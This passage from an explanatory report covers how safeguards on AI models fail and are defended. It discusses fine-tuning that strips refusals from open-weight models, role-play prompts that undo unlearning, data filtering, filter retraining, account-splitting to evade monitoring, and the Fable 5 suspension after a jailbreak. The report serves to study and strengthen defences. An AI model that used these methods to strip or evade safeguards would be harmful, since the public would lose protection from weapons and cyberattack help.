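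A downloaded model has no guard, and the attacker can work on a private copy for as long as they like. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting good training data might be a bigger obstacle, but they consider it unclear how much this would slow an attacker.

Tse and colleagues think that mainly well-resourced actors will tamper with the largest models, because even running one takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But only one skilled team has to succeed, since it can then publish the altered model for everyone else. A defence therefore has to discourage every capable team, not just the average attacker. If 200 teams could remove a model's safeguards and each had only a 1% chance of doing so and publishing the result, the chance that at least one would do it would be about 87%. Casper and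 colleagues report that people have already published thousands of open-weight language models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

The case for making safety training harder to remove is stronger when the person fine-tuning the model isn't an attacker. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records isn't trying to remove the refusals, so the defence doesn't have to withstand a determined effort. CRL's lower score after harmless fine-tuning is a modest example of this benefit, and CRL achieved it without TAR's loss of general knowledge. Delaying attackers can also be valuable if a developer uses the time. A few extra weeks before a stripped version of a new model appears would let software companies find and fix flaws that the model could help attackers exploit, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning don't take weeks.

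A developer that can't rely on its safeguards should assume they are gone when deciding whether to release a model. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after fine-tuning, and setting the threshold for dangerous abilities lower than for a closed model. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models. Few developers have published results from this kind of fine-tuning attack. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported running one before release.

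Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then offered it through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gives outsiders a chance to find problems while the company can still withdraw the model, but it doesn't make the refusals any harder to remove afterwards. The American developer Thinking Machines also supports staged release in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), and says it is researching whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence. If they can, a developer could release a model without them, and an attacker who removed its refusals would gain much less.

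## Does it help to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model?

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model does help, at least in biology, and it has made open-weight models harder to misuse than any safeguard added after training. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so an attacker only has to make it willing to answer, which can take as few as ten examples. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to teach it, which usually takes much more text. In 2025, models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous knowledge resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, while earlier defences had lasted several hundred at most. But 10,000 steps cost only about $50 in computing, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt.

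### Erasing knowledge after training

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training and adjusts the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. This tends to damage other abilities too. A common alternative, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's activations on that subject by minimising

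‖h′(x) − u‖² + α × ‖h′(z) − h(z)‖²

Here x is text on the unwanted subject, z is other text, and h and h′ are the activations of the original model and the model in training. The first term pulls the activations for unwanted text towards a random vector u, and the second keeps the activations for other text close to the original model's. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

After unlearning, models often do badly on ordinary questions about the subject, but the knowledge is easy to recover. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested four unlearning methods on a small Llama model, and role-play prompts recovered about 80% of the supposedly forgotten facts without retraining. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on part of the Harry Potter books reversed the effect of a standard unlearning method within ten steps.

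Unlearning therefore has much the same weakness as refusal training. It seems to leave most of the knowledge in the weights and block only the usual ways of reaching it.

### Filtering the training data

In the best-known test of filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. To measure dangerous knowledge without publishing any, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The answers are fairly harmless but related to what someone would need to make a biological weapon.

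The filter has two stages. The first searches the training documents for key terms that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on these subjects, and flags any document that contains at least two of them. In the second, a small classifier reads the flagged documents and lets the harmless ones back in. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded everything flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

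WMDP-Bio, the usual test, would have overstated what the models knew, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it. The researchers therefore removed items that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers found no loss of ability on subjects outside biology, but they warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

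The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using 305 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subjects, about 1/1,800 of the amount of text in the original training. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breakers.

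Adding false information worked less well. The researchers had another model rewrite the dangerous documents with mistakes, then mixed these into the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

The $50 estimate for computing comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) and assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text may be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and material about actual weapons should be harder to collect. But one group could collect the text for everyone else, as with removing refusals.

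### Dangerous material in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard at first but easy after reading the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. An attacker could get the same effect by connecting the model to a search engine.

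The researchers reply that the model may not add much, because someone with a search engine could look up the information without it. This is only partly reassuring, since the US Government Accountability Office found that chatbots can save an attacker a lot of time even when the information is public.

Circuit breakers partly address this weakness, because they also disrupt the model's processing of dangerous text in the prompt. Models with both defences resisted the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. None of the models resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned them and then supplied the text.

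A closed model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage. A company could keep dangerous biology out of the model and give only trusted researchers access to a database that contains it.

### More precise filters

The result depends heavily on how the filtering is done. In an Anthropic study published in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The filter therefore removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss elsewhere. The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

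OpenAI filtered harmful content out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. The two models then did about equally well on biology, perhaps because the halved datasets still contained enough text to learn the subject.

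Removing individual words and phrases is more precise than removing whole documents, since a harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They removed medical content, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep biology. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the computation.

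A developer may still want the model to refuse questions about the missing subject, because a wrong answer about medicine can be harmful. After the same refusal training, the model trained on token-filtered data refused medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, with no notable increase in false refusals. The model trained on document-filtered data refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

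Filtering normally requires a separate model for each combination of subjects to be left out. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead train one model with a removable module for each sensitive subject. Text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time. The developer can delete that module before releasing the weights, or switch it on for a trusted virologist. Without its modules, the model performed about as poorly on the sensitive subjects as a filtered one, and was about as hard to retrain on them, at every size from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The method also did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels.

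### How hard is the knowledge to put back?

A developer can also use the removed documents to make the subject harder to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data, then interrupted training every 50 steps for one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles each model needed in fine-tuning to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

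| Model size (weights) | Filtered documents | Filtered tokens | Filtered documents, then unlearning | Filtered documents with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The attack on the largest model took about 20 times longer with gradient ascent during training than with filtering alone. Gradient ascent hardly affected the model's prediction of general text, but reduced its performance on biology somewhat more.

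But the filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of training, about the length of a novel, to match an unfiltered one, and even the best-defended model needed about 2 million. Both figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs specific facts to answer questions about them. The unfiltered models in this study were also small and lightly trained, so matching them didn't take much text.

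Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question the *Deep Ignorance* result more directly. Two models with different weights can give exactly the same answers but learn at different speeds. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, then repeated this after changing the filtered model's weights in a way that left its answers the same.

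| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once an attacker takes this into account. Their results on new questions are less clear-cut. Rewriting the weights closed more than half of the gap, and the remaining six points could be partly chance, since there were only three runs of each. The test was also much shorter than the original attack. The finding is still a serious challenge, because the change takes few resources and O'Brien and colleagues didn't test against it.

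### Three objections

One objection to filtering is that a model might work out the missing knowledge from harmless science. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question, because language models can sometimes infer facts that no single training document states. The protein study by Maiwald and colleagues offers some evidence that models can do this. They trained models on protein sequences instead of text and left out all proteins from viruses. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, their predictions of the effects of mutations in viral proteins still improved 36% as much as the unfiltered models' predictions did, evidently because general knowledge of proteins carried over.

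Even so, 36% leaves a large gap, and the gap grew with model size. Rathi and Radford found the same trend in language models, as did Roland and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues add that scientific knowledge of this kind is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so it should be hard to reconstruct. But the largest model in any of these studies had 6.9 billion weights, and much larger models that reason at length might infer considerably more.

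Another objection is that filtering suits biology better than hacking. An attacker and a defender need nearly the same knowledge of software, so removing it would make the model a worse programmer. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge about as well as filtering would, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers, not whether it could break into a computer. Wallace and colleagues found that most of gpt-oss's failures in hacking exercises came from general problems such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Developers are trying to fix those problems for other uses, so a filter on security texts probably wouldn't limit a model's hacking ability for long.

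Filtering is also a poor way to change a model's behaviour, as opposed to its knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that it seems to work better for broad fields than for narrow behaviours. Models trained on data without toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak, perhaps because they had fewer examples of what to avoid. In *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, one of the models that failed against tampering that required few resources had been through safety pretraining, which is meant to build in safe behaviour from the start.

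The remaining objection is that larger models may relearn from less data. Rathi and Radford found that as their models grew, the fine-tuning needed to restore the missing knowledge shrank as a share of the original training. In Glarou and Jaggi's table, the absolute amount even fell slightly for models trained on filtered documents, but it rose more than fivefold with gradient ascent. In the protein models, the share rose with size, though restoring the largest one still cost only about $80. The objection applies even more to unlearning, the main alternative to filtering, because it weakened faster with size than filtering did in Rathi and Radford's tests.

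### Testing the worst case

Filtering can fail and fine-tuning can remove refusals, so a developer can test a model before release by attacking it. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b is the most thorough published example. In it, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training data and several million dollars of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

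The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its abilities. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser, and on hacking exercises. In biology, the trained model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

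The extra training helped much less with hacking. Scores on professional exercises rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. The model never completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model hadn't reached the company's high-risk threshold in either field.

OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training, so its comparison with other open-weight models probably underestimates what an attacker could get from the others. It may also underestimate what an attacker could get from OpenAI's model, because Wallace and colleagues say that further pretraining on the documents they had filtered out might have added more, and they didn't try it.

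It is also risky to judge a release only by whether it makes things worse than they already are. If every developer may go slightly beyond the best model available, a series of small steps can lead to a very dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering the absolute risk as well.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, turn this kind of test into a number. They estimate a model's usable dangerous ability by multiplying the share of harmful requests it complies with, c, by its accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects, a. The safety gap is the difference in this product before and after someone removes the safeguards:

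gap = c(after) × a(after) − c(before) × a(before)

Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests and answers 70% of the questions correctly. Its score is the product of the two, 0.035. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the score rises to 0.665, a gap of 0.63. For a smaller model with the same compliance rates but 40% accuracy, the gap is 0.36.

Dombrowski and colleagues compared the dangerous knowledge scores of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion weights, before and after tampering. The gap between the two scores grew with model size. One would expect this if larger models know more and their refusals are no harder to remove. Good refusals can therefore make a powerful model look safer than it is, because they lower its score before tampering but have little effect on its score afterwards.

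Filtering should reduce the gap by lowering accuracy in both cases. However, the measure can't fall to zero even for a model that knows nothing, because guessing among four choices gives an accuracy of 25%. In the same example, the gap would still be about 0.23. The measure also uses separate sets of questions for compliance and accuracy, so it doesn't test whether the answers to the harmful requests are correct. The researchers chose this compromise because publishing expert answers to such requests would be dangerous.

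### What developers do now

Many developers filter their pretraining data to some extent, but they seldom say how. Casper and colleagues note that the documents published with models often omit how much data the developer removed. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" and could easily afford this kind of work. She attributes the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

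Makers of biological models are more open about what they leave out of their training data. The developers of Evo 2, which is trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

Testing models with their safeguards removed was rare in mid-2025, when Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what the main developers of open-weight models had disclosed. Meta said it had assessed Llama for risks related to weapons, but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba published a short safety test of Qwen2.5 that covered crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove the safeguards before testing.

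## What happens once a safeguard has failed in use?

The developer of a closed model can investigate, close the accounts involved, retrain its filters and, if necessary, switch the model off. Repairs often take only days, but they mainly cover the reported jailbreak and others like it. The developer of an open-weight model can do almost none of this. Little public evidence exists about misuse, so it is hard to say how often failed safeguards lead to real harm.

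### What attackers have done so far

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers use tools designed for red-teaming, which let AI agents carry out attacks. They combine these tools with cheap open models or with access to closed models that they buy from illegal resellers. One of the tools was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

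The models seem to have made these attacks faster and cheaper without making them more sophisticated. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But an AI agent searches exhaustively, so it can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

It is unclear how many of these attacks involved a failed safeguard. Someone with an open model may have removed its refusals or jailbroken it, or the model may never have refused. Buying access from a reseller gets around a company's customer checks, but the buyer may still need a jailbreak.

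Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention two cases that involved jailbreaks. The terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly teaching its members to jailbreak models to get help fixing weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither shows how much the models' answers helped.

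These reports can't show which route attackers prefer. A developer can report only the misuse it notices, and it never sees what people do with a downloaded model. Victims of an attack may not know that a model was involved.

### Finding the attacker

A filter has to run while the user waits. Monitoring afterwards can use slower classifiers that need more compute, so it may find jailbreaks that the filter missed. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report says the company also monitors the systems it invites red-teamers to attack. Since it knows who those attackers are, it can check whether the monitoring finds them.

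Monitoring works best against long projects. Suppose it flags just 5% of the harmful exchanges that get past the filters, independently of one another. If an attacker needs 50 such exchanges, the chance that it flags at least one is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

An attacker can weaken account closures by using several accounts. With ten accounts and five exchanges on each, each account has only about a 23% chance of being flagged. The developer would close two or three accounts on average, and the attacker could carry on with the rest unless the developer linked them. Illegal resellers make this tactic easier. In GAO's investigation, account suspensions didn't stop the investigators from getting their plans.

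Anthropic also pays outside firms to look for jailbreaks and stolen access keys on public forums and black markets. It rewards people who report universal jailbreaks for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in 2025 the rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. If a good jailbreak takes a skilled person 50 hours to find, the top reward is equivalent to $520 an hour. The rewards give finders a reason to go to Anthropic, but only while criminals don't offer much more. The company said it would watch black-market prices and might raise its rewards.

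### How fast can a developer repair a filter?

When somebody reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic has a language model write many variations on it and retrains the filter on them. According to its 2025 report, training takes 30 to 40 minutes and testing another one or two hours. Deploying the new filter can take days, so the company gave 1 to 10 days as the usual repair time.

To test the method, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date, trained a filter on variations of the older prompts, and tested it on the newer ones. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date made the test more realistic, because people had written the test prompts after the ones used for training. But the test was still static, because nobody had written those prompts against the retrained filter. The retraining also increased false refusals on difficult biology questions.

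Some jailbreaks exploit the design of the filter, so training it on more examples doesn't fix them. Anthropic expected changes to the design to take weeks or months. The attacks that hid a harmful exchange from separate filters on the prompt and the answer exploited the design in this way, and the company eventually replaced both filters with one that checks the whole exchange.

How much protection fast repairs give depends on how often new jailbreaks appear. If the periods don't overlap, the share of the year in which a public jailbreak works is roughly

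jailbreaks per year × days each one works / 365

If seven jailbreaks appear in a year and each works for five days, a working jailbreak is available on about 10% of days. In May 2025, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on 10% to 20% of days, or fewer.

A public jailbreak that works only one day in ten could still be enough for some attackers. During a 90-day weapons project, it would work on about nine days, and an attacker could save up questions for them. Anthropic thought this would help the attacker only a little, because a non-expert would need further advice as problems came up, but it admitted that it wasn't confident about this. Someone might get a good plan in a short time and carry it out without further help.

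### Giving the strongest models only to people the developer trusts

Some requests are harmful or harmless depending on who makes them. A company may hire a security specialist to break into its own network, and the specialist's requests can look just like a criminal's, with nothing in the wording to show a filter who has permission. Anthropic therefore has Fable 5's filters block this kind of work until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. It offers the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme that helps them find and fix flaws in their own software.

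Choosing those organisations has become harder as the programme has grown. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the programme began in April 2026 with 12 American partners and an earlier Mythos model, and soon added about 40 American software companies. The US government later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more.

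According to the same report, the additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The company named in other news reports said there was no basis for this suspicion. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Vetted access is easy to withdraw, but it doesn't help much if the developer and the government disagree about whom to trust. This disagreement had already damaged relations between Anthropic and security officials by the time Fable 5 came out.

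### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. three days later, the company received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. A letter from Congress to the department, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), describes the order as a licence requirement under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

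US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched off both models for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign.

Anthropic confirms that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He also said that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the order, and that the law didn't require them to.

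Most of what is known about the hours before the order comes from unnamed sources. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on June 11, during a call about something else, and that officials suggested telling the treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. An official said the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the newest model. Both sides had reasons to present events in their own favour.

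They also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic tested several other models, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. According to Fortune (2026), security experts made a similar argument in an open letter, saying that AI had been finding flaws and writing working attack code at superhuman levels since the previous year.

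Even if Amazon's examples were harmless, officials had good reason to ask what else the technique could unlock. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself had decided the version without these safeguards was too dangerous to release to the public. If people could easily get past the safeguards, Fable 5 might be too dangerous as well.

Anthropic answered that the technique had only reached the filter's safety margin. This is a range of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks anyway, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past it still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If its account is right, the safeguards worked roughly as intended, and withdrawing the model within hours looks like an overreaction. Outsiders can't be sure without seeing the government's evaluation.

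Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. That figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't show how well the filter would stop others. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after the suspension. The repair may have taken much less time, since the two sides were also negotiating. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and said it was setting up a team to check for jailbreak reports around the clock.

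The order may not have been lawful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't designed these powers for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

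After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Ratings run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on each of the four criteria described earlier, and the total gives a provisional rating, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another weakness.

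A jailbreak gets a CJS-0 rating if it gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer, even if it is easy to use and widely known. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would probably get this rating. An official would rate it higher if they thought the same technique might find flaws that other models couldn't. The scale would have made the disagreement clearer, but the two sides would still have needed more tests to settle it.

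A rating can also fall without any repair, as in the earlier Log4Shell example. As open-weight models get better at finding software flaws, an attacker gains less from jailbreaking a closed model to find the same flaws. Lowering the rating for this reason is sensible if the aim is to decide which repairs are most urgent. But a falling rating could also mean that the danger has spread to models that nobody can repair.

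### Who should hear about a jailbreak?

Developers need outsiders to tell them about jailbreaks. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's fixed jailbreaks, turned out to be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers often have no safe way to report what they find. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both authors have direct experience of the problem but also an interest in better terms for testers.

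Only OpenAI and Anthropic have formal programmes for reporting jailbreaks, according to an August 2026 article. Researchers must be accepted and sign a secrecy agreement before they can report jailbreaks related to biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's agreement, they need the company's permission to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is unclear whether researchers may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The companies rate the reports themselves, using criteria that researchers can't see.

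Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Researchers may also face legal trouble because testing for harmful answers breaks the companies' terms of use. Promises not to take legal action against good-faith security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

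Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Anyone who reads about a working jailbreak can use it until the company fixes it, and the prompts and answers may themselves contain dangerous information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and would let companies keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. Google gives a different reason for not running such a programme. It says that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

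Other reasons for secrecy protect the company more than the public. A universal jailbreak is embarrassing for a developer that advertises its safeguards, and a written report might later help someone sue it for negligence. The Fable 5 case gave developers another reason to be nervous, since a report about a fairly minor jailbreak led to a company's best model being taken off the market. But the case also put pressure on Anthropic to be more open. The company now has a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that anyone can use without signing a secrecy agreement. Researchers aren't paid, but they can tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

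Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, rate them and warn all affected developers and governments at once. Researchers could publish a general description once the companies have had time to fix the problem. Software security has worked similarly since 1988, when the American centre CERT/CC began coordinating reports of flaws. In July 2026, university researchers released a tool that sends reports about AI to the same centre, but it will help only if developers take part.

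This approach is harder to apply to jailbreaks than to ordinary software flaws. One technique may work on several companies' models, and a filter that stops the original version may miss a new variant. Publication could also help people attack open-weight models, whose existing copies will never get the repair. It therefore makes sense to publish how serious a jailbreak was and how long the repair took, but to wait longer before explaining how it worked.

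### When the developer can't take the model back

A developer can also hold a model back until its safeguards are better. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a developer's choice of safeguards, and the way it tests them, determines whether people can misuse its AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. He also revealed a delay in training in that essay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Such a delay can give a company more time to build and test safeguards before its next release.

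Waiting matters even more for an open-weight model, because its developer can't correct a mistake after release. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within about five hours of receiving the government's letter. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, the order could only have stopped it from distributing more copies.

Companies can also loosen their filters. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology filter so that it blocked far fewer harmless requests. A company that runs its own model can start with strict safeguards and relax them as it learns more, then tighten them again if relaxing them proves to be a mistake. The developer of an open-weight model has to decide before release which abilities and knowledge to include, and can change that decision only for the next model.

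Once people are misusing an open-weight model, most of the remaining defences are outside it, but they can still help against cyberattacks. Martin reports that current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although later ones may be stealthier. The NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Organisations can protect themselves this way whether an attacker jailbroke a closed model, bought access from a reseller or downloaded an open model.
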